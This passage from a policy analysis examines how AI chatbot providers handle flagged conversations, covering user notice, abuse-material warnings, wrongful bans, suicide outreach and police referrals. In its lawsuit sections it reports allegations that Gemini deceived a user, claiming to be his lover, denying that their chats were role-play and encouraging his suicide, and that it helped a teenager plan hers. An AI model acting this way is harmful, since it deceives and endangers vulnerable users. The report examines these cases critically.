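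These are serious concerns, but they are weaker when the provider has banned the user, because the user will discover the ban at the next login. Silence then hides only the reason, which a guilty user can probably guess but an innocent one may not. The argument for secrecy is much stronger when the provider has reported the user to the police and left the account open, because the user doesn't know that anything has happened.

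Delayed notice is a possible compromise, and American law already uses it when the government demands a user's data. Under the Stored Communications Act, a court can forbid a provider to tell the user about a demand if notice would endanger someone's safety, lead the user to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardize an investigation. When the government itself must notify the user, it can obtain a delay of up to 90 days at a time. Once a secrecy order expires, the provider may tell the user, and several large technology companies have policies of doing so.

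For a flag, this would mean telling the user at once that the provider has restricted the account and under which rule, but not mentioning any referral until disclosure was safe. When the police demand data, a court decides whether secrecy is justified, but a provider acting on its own flag would decide for itself and might never send the notice. The police would have little reason to remind it. A fixed limit would help, perhaps the same 90 days, after which a senior employee would have to justify any further silence in writing. Delay also harms innocent users, who cannot challenge a police report they haven't heard of. In the most urgent cases, the timing of the notice hardly matters, because the user finds out when officers arrive.

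### Warnings to people who seek abuse material

Under a scheme OpenAI announced in November 2026, ChatGPT immediately interrupts attempts to find child sexual abuse material with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user toward help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available, according to Newsroom America. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI must still file the reports that American law requires.

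ChatGPT already blocked these requests (Technopolis News, *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings*, 2026), so the new element is an attempt to change what the person does next. OpenAI took advice from Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher who had led the evaluation of a similar scheme on Pornhub.

That scheme, reThink, ran on Pornhub's British site from March 2022. If a visitor searched for any of more than 28,000 banned terms, a warning and a simple chatbot appeared and directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential service for people worried about their sexual behavior toward children, according to the IWF's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. (The IWF, or Internet Watch Foundation, is a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet.) *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot was displayed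 2.8 million times up to August 2023, which led to 1,656 requests for more information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. Their slides, *reThink Chatbot*, add that the helpline identified 46 callers and online chatters who had used the chatbot.

This does very little to get people into treatment, producing about six requests for information per 10,000 displays. But even a few dozen people seeking help could matter a great deal to the children around them, and each extra display costs almost nothing.

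The evidence on deterrence is more encouraging. Searches for abuse material fell over the course of the trial, and most sessions that triggered the warning did not appear to include another such search. Scanlan concluded that "the deterrence messages do work," according to WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*. However, the second finding covers sessions rather than people. Someone who saw the warning could have come back later or gone to another site, and the fall on Pornhub would look the same. An earlier randomized experiment, published in 2022, partly addresses this doubt. Jeremy Prichard, one of Scanlan's co-authors, and other researchers set up a decoy site advertising "barely legal" pornography. People who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter than people who saw none. The experiment tested interest in legal material, so it is only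 indirect evidence about people who seek images of abuse.

ChatGPT's warning could be a stronger deterrent than Pornhub's, because OpenAI usually has the user's email address and can take away the account. This also makes a mistaken warning more harmful. A Pornhub visitor who triggered the warning by accident could close it and carry on, but a ChatGPT user loses a day's access and gets a mark on their record. Removing the conversation also removes the text a wrongly accused user would need for an appeal. OpenAI could fix this by letting users who appeal refer to the removed chat and having a reviewer read it in full. The scheme is too new to have produced any results.

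### Wrongful bans

Providers do ban users by mistake. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned about 42,000 bans, according to its *System trust reporting*. Many of these bans may have involved a user's location or suspected spam rather than danger. It is harder to establish whether a particular ban was a mistake, because the provider holds the evidence and rarely discusses it.

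Most of the public information comes from banned users. An Australian author wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, that the company had banned them under its child abuse policy for erotic fiction about characters aged 22 and over. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a programmer suspected that instructions for a bot meant to filter out forbidden content had triggered the ban. Another user, in *Account Deactivated*, described losing access in July 2026 and having an appeal rejected without explanation. In November, VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) collected complaints from paying subscribers who said OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes.

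Nobody has confirmed these stories, and people with something to hide have good reason to tell similar ones. But the complaint about speed deserves an answer, because if OpenAI does reject appeals within minutes, it seems unlikely that anyone has read a long conversation carefully.

Better classifiers should reduce mistakes. OpenAI estimates that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. At fal, a company that tested it early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, according to Newsroom America. The other 28% presumably included some harmless images, and a provider that banned people on the classifier's score alone would have banned whoever uploaded them.

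The best-documented wrongful ban involved a photo service rather than a chatbot. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that a San Francisco father, whom she called Mark, had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. Mark explained the medical reason in an appeal, but Google rejected it without further explanation. After the police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, he appealed again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

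Mark had lost his email, contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, which he also got through Google. The investigator who cleared him tried to reach him by phone and email, but neither worked, so Mark learned the result from a letter.

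## Contacting a user at risk of suicide, or someone close to them

Closing an account does little to keep a suicidal user alive. To help, the provider has to contact the user outside the chat, or someone who knows them, without making things worse.

### Why suicide calls for a different response

When a user is suicidal, the privacy and safety at stake both belong to the user, whereas a threat against a neighbor requires the provider to weigh the user's privacy against someone else's safety. A suicidal user can also often say what would help. The provider therefore has good reason to approach the user first and involve others only if that fails or there is no time to try.

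The danger can also come and go quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability within one conversation. Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001), in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, interviewed 153 survivors of nearly lethal attempts and found that about a quarter had acted within five minutes of deciding to. Many people who get through such a moment never die by suicide. Richard Seiden (1978), in *Where Are They Now?*, traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off a San Francisco bridge, and about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Even an hour's interruption can therefore matter greatly. But a reviewer who reads a conversation two days later, for example, has probably missed that moment and can at best help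 with the next one.

Nobody predicts suicide well. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will kill themselves over the next couple of years. The strongest predictor is past self-harm, which a provider usually knows about only if the user has mentioned it. Even a careful reviewer will mostly contact people who would have lived anyway, so the contact must do very little harm.

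Telling others about a user's suicidal thoughts can do a lot of damage. Some people avoid helplines or hide these thoughts from clinicians because they fear being forced into a hospital. If users believed that ChatGPT would report them, some would stop confiding in it. The provider would then have nothing to flag, and people who hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists, as Sophie Rottenberg did, would have one fewer place to voice them.

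### OpenAI's rules for adults and for teenagers

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". But in September it said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. When it introduced parental controls later that month, it was still working on "the right process and circumstances" for calling the police or other emergency services.

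OpenAI still appears not to notify the police when an adult is at risk of suicide, since its April 2026 policy describes doing so only for risks to others. For self-harm, ChatGPT offers crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or loved ones, and in the most serious cases directs them to seek emergency help. The policy also covers alerts to parents, but not what happens if no parent answers. It is unclear whether OpenAI finished the process for calling emergency services about a teenager, or has ever used it.

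The rule for minors depends on knowing which users are minors. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and to treat doubtful cases as under 18. If the software mistook a 25-year-old with no linked parent for a teenager, the rule, read literally, would have OpenAI contact the authorities about an adult, which its other policy is meant to avoid.

Other providers do not seem to go further. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support. Anthropic used a classifier to show a crisis banner, and Google's published approach for Gemini was to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Both measures work during the conversation and don't address a danger that a reviewer finds later.

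OpenAI's restraint seems right as a general rule but is hard to defend in every case. If a user writes that a suicide attempt is under way and a reviewer reads the message within minutes, an ambulance may be the only thing that can help, and privacy is a weak reason not to call one.

### A message to the user

The least intrusive way to follow up on a retrospective flag is to write to the user. No large provider appears to have announced that its staff do this routinely, but the steps would be simple. A reviewer would read the conversation and decide whether the user might still be at risk. If so, the company would send an email or phone notification to ask how the user is, give a local helpline and perhaps invite a reply.

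Messaging the user directly doesn't require telling anyone else. The message arrives within seconds, so most of the delay comes from the queue for review. It can fail if the user never opens it or if it goes to an old email address, and it can do harm if a violent partner reads it first. The subject line therefore shouldn't mention suicide, although a vague one makes the message easier to ignore.

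OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry earlier warning signs into later chats, are the closest practice now in use to contacting a user about a flagged conversation. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because someone who has confided a suicidal thought may not do so again if the chatbot gets the details wrong.

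### What trials of letters and postcards found

There is unusually good evidence that brief, friendly messages can help people who have been suicidal. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom, 2001) studied people who had been in psychiatric hospitals in San Francisco because they were depressed or suicidal. A month after discharge, 843 of them had declined further treatment or dropped out of it. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of these people to receive letters and 454 to receive none.

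A member of staff who had met the patient in hospital wrote short letters saying they hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear back, without asking the patient to do anything. Patients received 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often. In the first two years, 1.8% of those who received letters killed themselves, against 3.5% of those who did not. The gap then narrowed and had disappeared by the fourteenth year. The result is striking for something so cheap, but it rests on about two dozen deaths in those first two years, so a few more or fewer would have changed the result.

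Later trials gave mixed results. *Postcards from the EDge project* (Carter, Clover and colleagues, 2005) tested sending eight postcards over a year to patients whom a hospital in Newcastle, Australia, had treated for self-poisoning. Similar shares of patients returned after poisoning themselves again (15.1% with postcards, 17.3% without), but the postcard group had 101 such returns in total, against 192 in the other group, because fewer people came back repeatedly. *Postcards in Persia* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Sarjami and colleagues, 2011) followed 2,300 patients in Tehran and found that 3.0% of those who received postcards attempted suicide within a year, against 5.1% of the others. A smaller trial in Christchurch, New Zealand, found no significant benefit once the researchers allowed for patients' earlier self-harm.

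Text messages are closer to what an AI provider could send. *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention* (Comtois, Kerbrat and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of them with 658 American soldiers and Marines. The texts made no significant difference to either main outcome, which were current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to a hospital stay or medical evacuation. But 9% of those who received texts attempted suicide during the year, compared with 15% of those who did not. Suicide attempts were a secondary outcome, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

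Reviews that pool the trials suggest that contact may reduce self-harm and suicide attempts, but they have not established that it reduces deaths. *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards* (Milner, Carter and colleagues, 2015) found about a third fewer repeat episodes of self-harm or attempted suicide per person, but no significant fall in the number of people who repeated. A more recent meta-analysis, *Caring contacts for suicide prevention* (Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, 2023), found fewer suicide attempts after a year. Suicide is rare enough, even among former patients, that most trials are too small to detect an effect on deaths.

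This evidence may not apply well to strangers whom software has flagged. The patients in San Francisco knew the person who wrote to them and why the hospital had their address. A ChatGPT user may first learn from the message that an employee has read their conversation, which could feel more like surveillance than care. Clinicians had also established that the patients were in trouble, whereas software may flag someone who has only quoted a song lyric. Finally, the trials tested repeated contact over months or years, and nobody knows whether a single email works.

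A large provider could study the effects of these messages. It could ask users in advance whether they would accept them, randomly vary the wording and timing, and have independent researchers compare the outcomes. Deaths would be hard to measure because the provider often never hears about them, but it could ask users whether the message had helped and whether it had discouraged them from confiding again.

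### An alert to a parent

OpenAI's alerts to parents work only if a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 have linked their accounts. If the software then detects possible self-harm, a small team of specially trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out. Parents cannot read the conversation, and OpenAI promises to share only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

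MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported at the launch that parents should expect ChatGPT's alerts to arrive hours after a conversation was flagged. Some teenagers will be in danger for longer than that, and a parent who is alerted the next morning can still lock up medicines and call a doctor. But parents can't rely on an alert that takes hours in an emergency, and they may wrongly assume that no alert means their child is fine.

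Teenagers can also get around the alerts. They can unlink their accounts at any time, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). Some will never have linked them, and others will use a second account their parents don't know about. Teenagers determined to hide their distress have the most reason to do these things, so the alerts probably work best for families who already talk to each other.

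OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and thinks sending them is better than staying silent. That seems right for most families, since a false alarm usually leads to no more than an awkward conversation. An alert can do much more harm in a home where a parent is violent, or where a gay teenager is in despair because of what their parents would do if they knew. Even from an alert without a transcript, such a parent learns that the child has been confiding in someone. The reviewer may see evidence of abuse in the chat, but OpenAI has not explained what its staff do then. In August 2025 it was considering letting teenagers name another trusted adult, with their parents' oversight, but the trusted contact feature it launched the next year was for adults only.

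A case against Google suggests what an alert can achieve. In November 2026, a North Carolina family sued over their 13-year-old daughter's conversations with Gemini, which she used on a school laptop. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the complaint says that Gemini helped her plan her suicide, and that another company's monitoring software flagged a document she had titled "Funeral" and sent the school a crisis alert. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and watched her write a suicide note while her father stepped in. The family's lawyers allege in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that Gemini never alerted the parents or the school.

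No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, the alert worked because it came while the girl was still writing and because one of her parents was at home. Her mother could also read the text, which OpenAI's system would not have allowed. That restriction protects most teenagers' privacy, but here it would have left her parents guessing how serious the danger was.

### A notice to a trusted contact

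OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026. It lets an adult user name one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week, or the feature stays off. Either person can end the arrangement later.

If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves. Reviewers then read the exchange, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief email, text message or in-app notification with the general reason, a request to check in on the user and a link to advice on how to do so. The message contains no details or quotations from the chat.

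Telling the user before notifying their contact is considerate and gives them a chance to ask for help in their own words. But someone who does not want to be stopped could use that time to delete the contact. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover whether deleting the contact then would prevent the notice.

The one-hour target covers the review, not the time the contact takes to respond. A friend who is asleep won't see the notice until morning, and since the user can name only one person, nobody else receives it. The choice of contact can also become outdated. A user may have named a partner and then gone through the breakup that led to the crisis, so the notice would go to someone they don't want to hear from. A yearly reminder to confirm the contact and the option to name a second would be easy ways to fix part of this.

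The notice's lack of detail is harder to fix. In the example of the user who wrote about the key to his father's gun cabinet, the father could save his son's life by moving the key, but he would learn from the notice only that self-harm had come up in a worrying way. This is a serious loss because making guns and other lethal means harder to get is a standard part of safety planning for suicidal people. OpenAI could let users decide in advance whether the contact may learn about such a specific danger. Some users who would never share a transcript would agree to that.

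OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have named a contact, how many notices it has sent, or what happened afterward. A California law on companion chatbots will require some operators to report their crisis referrals, but those reports would not show whether a contact read a notice in time. Without such figures, the best argument for the feature is that users consent to it. Relying on consent is also its main weakness, because people who are isolated or don't expect a crisis are unlikely to sign up.

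### Sending someone to the door

A welfare check can reach a person who ignores every message, if someone knows where they are. Facebook has the longest public record of using software to prompt such checks. In 2017 it began scanning posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk. Reviewers checked what the software flagged, and staff called local responders if they believed the danger was immediate. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in November 2018 that Facebook had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year.

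That number does not show how many of the people were in danger, or how many the visit helped. Natasha Singer of The New York Times obtained police reports on a few cases for *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). In one, from Ohio, a woman told the officer she had no plan to kill herself. He told her she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there.

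Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the visits. Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in *Ethics, Transparency, and Public Health at the Intersection of Innovation and Facebook's Suicide Prevention Efforts* (2019) that Facebook was doing something close to medical research without the consent and oversight that researchers need. The legal scholar Mason Marks warned in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019) of needless hospital stays and violent encounters with the police. Both objections are stronger for a chatbot, because people write to ChatGPT partly when nobody else is there, whereas many Facebook posts are meant for an audience and some are pleas for friends to respond.

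Welfare checks have ended in deaths, though the United States keeps no reliable national count. In 2019, police in State College, Pennsylvania, went to the apartment of Osaze Osagie, a 29-year-old with schizophrenia, after his father received alarming texts from him and asked for help. An officer shot and killed him. The police said Osagie had come at them with a knife, and the local prosecutor brought no charges. The people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted before their workshop warned that emergency intervention was especially fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

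A forced hospital stay can also leave someone worse off. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors were much readier than others to hospitalize people, and it was largely chance which doctor a person saw. This let the researchers estimate the effect of hospitalization on people whom some doctors would admit and others wouldn't. For these people, it roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The finding doesn't apply to people whom any doctor would admit, but a reviewer who has only a transcript is likely to send the police to many borderline cases.

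Crisis lines handle this better because their counselors can talk to the person. Gould, Lake and colleagues examined 491 calls from people in immediate danger in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016). In about a quarter of the calls, counselors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. In most of the others, they persuaded the caller to take some step toward safety. A provider that sends the police because of an old conversation skips this attempt at persuasion. It would do better to offer the user a call or live chat with a trained counselor, and to make an uninvited visit only as a last resort.

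### How many people outreach would have to cover

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report*. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the percentage. At a billion weekly users, it would be 1.5 million. Many people are probably counted in more than one week, and the estimate depends on OpenAI's own methods for detecting rare conversations.

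Spending five minutes reviewing each of 1.2 million people a week would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time staff. That would be expensive, but a company of OpenAI's size could probably afford it. Acting on the results would be harder. Police could not visit a million homes a week, and most of the visits would be to people who were never going to attempt suicide. An automatic message offering help could reach everyone at almost no cost, so it is especially important to learn whether such messages work.

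OpenAI estimates that over a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent in their conversations with ChatGPT, yet it describes the situations that lead to a trusted contact notice as rare. Either very few of these people have named a contact, or the reviewers require much more than an explicit sign of intent, or both. Most of them therefore get whatever ChatGPT tells them during the conversation and nothing afterwards.

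### Thirty-eight flags: *Gavalas v. Google*

The lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that Google did nothing after its systems repeatedly flagged his account. The suit's account, as reported in the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, begins in August 2025, when Gavalas, who was 36 and going through a divorce, was using Gemini for video games, shopping and travel. He soon moved to a $250-a-month version, which began to speak to him as a lover and, by September, called him its husband. It told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

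In late September, Gemini allegedly sent him to a storage center near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a robot that would become its body. The chatbot had encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy the evidence. He went with knives, but no truck came. A second trip on October 1 also failed. Gemini then told him that he could join it by leaving his body, and when he wrote that he was terrified of dying, it encouraged him to go on. He killed himself at home on October 2.

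Google's systems allegedly raised 38 flags within five weeks, which AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes as "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence. According to the complaint, Google left Gavalas's account unrestricted even after he had sent Gemini pictures of knives and a video of himself weeping and telling Gemini he loved it.

Google told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing, but according to the complaint, Gavalas asked whether this was a role-playing experience and Gemini told him it was not. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Google has asked the court to dismiss the case, and the two sides were still arguing over that request in July, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

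The hotline referrals are a weaker defense than they may seem, because if Gemini gave him the number many times, Google's software was repeatedly detecting signs of distress and repeating a response that hadn't worked. A sensible rule would require trying something else at that point, such as pausing the role-play or having a person read the conversation. The public doesn't know whether anyone at Google read it, or how serious each of the 38 flags was. The lawsuit does not include full transcripts, so the chats may look different in context.

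*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) suggests that Google could have restricted Gavalas's access or alerted the authorities, and that even adult users might need to designate an emergency contact. His father was an obvious candidate, since they were close and worked together every day. But Gemini had allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a spy, so he might have removed him as a contact or taken a worried phone call as proof that the chatbot was right. If contacted, his father would still have known that something was wrong, which he might not have learned any other way, and he could have come to the house.

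By his first trip to the airport, Gavalas was also a possible danger to strangers. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that he considered a "mass casualty attack". A policy like OpenAI's, which keeps the police out of self-harm cases, would still have allowed a reviewer to call them about a man driving to an airport with knives, and the reviewer would have had about three days to do so.

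## Reporting a user to the police: company policies and what followed

OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker before she killed anyone, and there is no public sign that Google reported Jonathan Gavalas. In several other cases in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported users to the authorities. One report probably helped protect a woman from a former boyfriend who was stalking her. After another, police went to the home of a man who said he had only lost his temper with a chatbot.

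### What the companies say they will do

OpenAI has published more than any other large provider about when it calls the police. The others mostly rely on general clauses in their privacy policies or rules, which they wrote as much for email, social networks and ordinary customer data as for chatbots.

| Company and date of wording | When it may go to the police | Is self-harm included? | How firm is the wording? |
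|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2026) | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Not for adults; possibly for teenagers | "We notify" |
| Anthropic (2025) | Disclosure is necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else | Allowed | May |
| Google (2025) | Disclosure is reasonably necessary to protect the safety of users or the public | Allowed | Will, if it believes this is necessary |
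| Meta (2025) | Genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety | Yes on Facebook; unclear for its chatbot | Describes working with police as its practice |
| Microsoft (2025) | Disclosure is necessary to help prevent death or serious injury | Allowed | Will, if it believes this is necessary |
| xAI (2025) | Disclosure is necessary to protect people's rights or safety | Not mentioned | May |
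| Character.AI (2025) | Disclosure is necessary to protect people's rights or safety | Not mentioned | May |

Microsoft's "will" is probably little firmer in practice than Anthropic's "may", because both clauses apply only once the company believes that disclosure is necessary. In these clauses, both companies tell users what can happen to their data, but neither promises anything to a person whom a user has threatened. OpenAI's wording is closer to a commitment, because it describes a kind of risk and what the company does about it. But OpenAI also decides whether the risk exists, and a threatened stranger has no obvious way to hold the company to its statement.

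The advantage of the broader clauses is that they would let a provider call an ambulance for an adult who is attempting suicide, though it is unclear whether any chatbot company does this.

OpenAI describes the reviewers who handle a case but doesn't say who makes the final decision on whether to refer it to the police. The other six companies don't appear to describe the reviewers' role in referrals at all. None of the seven seems to have published a list of what it sends to the police, so users can't know whether a report would include the chatbot's replies. None promises to tell users about a referral.

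Markus Brinsa, who writes about chatbot failures, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), he argues that the company's policies cover what it may do but not who does it, how fast, or at what threshold. He points to *AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published on November 23, 2026. Aaronson and Moreno looked for these details in what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta have published about violent content.

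Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls or rents, and can have staff read a flagged chat. Meta does the same for its own chatbot, but it also lets people download its Llama models, and no referral policy could cover conversations on other people's machines because Meta can't see them. Baidu, which makes the chatbot Ernie, is a Chinese company, and China prosecutes people for political speech that would be legal in Canada. A firm commitment to report dangerous users might therefore protect people in Canada but endanger dissidents in China. For this reason, it seems better for a policy to name the harm that justifies a report, as OpenAI's does, than to refer to "safety" in general.

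### From the reviewer to the front door

Once a provider decides to report someone, it has to work out who and where they are. It may have an email address, a phone number, payment details and an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. An IP address can lead police to a household, but it can't show who was typing. The account could also have been hacked.

The provider then has to choose whom to tell. When a user threatened people at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, the company went directly to the city's police. OpenAI has gone to the FBI, including about a user in Florida, and the FBI passed the information to local investigators. Going through the FBI makes sense if the provider doesn't know which town the user lives in, but another group of people must then read the report and decide how urgent it is.

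If the user is abroad, the report passes through more agencies. In a Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The report went through a cybercrime laboratory at the Ministry of Justice and then to the state police. In a South Korean case, Anthropic told the FBI, which told the national police agency, and officers then traced the user through his IP address, according to *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报). Each step can add a delay while someone comes on duty, translates the report or finds the right office.

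A report can also lose context as it passes from one agency to another. A reviewer who has read a long conversation will probably send only the worst passages with a short explanation. An agency that forwards the report may summarize that explanation, and a translator may miss that a sentence was sarcastic. The officers who visit the user may know only that an American company thinks this person is planning a killing.

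Evidence from child abuse reports, which American companies have sent in huge numbers for years, suggests this is a real problem. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed people throughout the reporting system and found that officers struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because platforms often left out important information. Reports about violence are far fewer, so police can give each one more attention, but these reports also depend more on context.

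Police can ask the provider for the rest of the conversation, but this may be slow when the provider is in another country. Foreign police seeking account contents from an American company have often had to use a treaty process, which a White House review group estimated in 2013 took about ten months on average. Investigators may therefore have only the first report when they decide whether to arrest someone.

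A direct line between providers and foreign police would remove some of these steps. OpenAI promised one to Canada after Tumbler Ridge. But the provider would have to decide for itself which police forces to trust with a user's name and address. For countries where it has no direct line, it could at least send the FBI a report ready to forward, with the original text, a translation, and the deadline for acting.

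### A case where a report probably helped

The best evidence that referrals can protect people comes from Florida. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that in March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait for her in a gym parking lot and, if she rejected him, to shoot her and then himself. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and told the FBI, and the resulting investigation led to his arrest.

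He pleaded guilty. The court gave him eight years' probation and ordered him to wear an electronic monitor for two years. It also banned him from contacting the woman or having weapons, according to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026).

Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. If so, he was further from carrying out the plan than the conversation suggested. However, investigators found that he had been harassing the woman since the breakup, phoning her from different numbers and contacting her on social media. The harassment matters more than anything he typed because it shows that he was already acting on his obsession, and it gave the police something to investigate besides a transcript. The court order now protects her from his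 stalking, even if he would never have shot her.

The conversation also contained a target, a method and a date, so it would have met even a strict reading of OpenAI's threshold. It is therefore weak evidence on whether the company was right to loosen its criteria.

OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo reports that it supported this claim with links to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which may be the analyst's case. The other is about the arrest in Brazil, where it is much harder to tell whether the report prevented a crime.

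### Fifty-four days in Brazil

The Brazilian user was a 36-year-old farmer in São Gabriel da Palha, a small town in the state of Espírito Santo. Police say his conversations with ChatGPT over about two months pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life, according to *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026). He asked about the effects of toxic substances. He also wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 (presumably reais) to kill him and the boy, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child.

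The report reached the state police on June 16, 2026. Brenno Andrade, the officer in charge, said the police gave it priority because the father was supposedly planning to kill his son by June 20. They arrested him on June 19 as he was leaving his house. If the June 20 date was right, the report would have come too late had OpenAI, the FBI or the ministry taken another week.

The police then failed to finish their investigation. On August 13, a court released the farmer because prosecutors had not charged him after 54 days in detention. It ordered him to wear an ankle monitor and to stay away from his son and the boy's mother. The court did not rule on whether he was guilty, and the restrictions suggest that it still saw some risk. OpenAI may have saved a child's life, or a disturbed man may have spent almost two months in detention over things he would never have done.

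His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This comes from a Kyrgyz news site's account of BBC reporting, which Rijo cites, so the details may be unreliable. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, that is a serious failing.

For example, the farmer told ChatGPT that he wanted to know where his desire to kill people came from. A prosecutor could read that as a confession, but the farmer could also have been asking for help with an urge that frightened him. What ChatGPT had just asked him might show which. His message about the money might have been an honest answer to a question about whether he had ever acted on the urge, or part of a story that he and ChatGPT were making up together. ChatGPT's replies could also make things look worse for him, for example if it had urged him to see a doctor and he had gone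 back to asking about poisons.

OpenAI has a stake in what the missing replies contain, because they would be evidence against the company if ChatGPT encouraged a user or gave him dangerous information. There is no indication that OpenAI held anything back for this reason. But a provider should not be able to choose what to send, and the simplest way to avoid suspicion is to always send both sides of the conversation.

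Other evidence could settle some of this. If the farmer did offer somebody money, the police could look for that person. Diniz's report does not establish that they found anyone.

### Threats against the provider itself

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Brinsa describes the case, relying on a police report obtained by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Anthropic banned the account and contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. As of September 4, he had not been arrested or charged.

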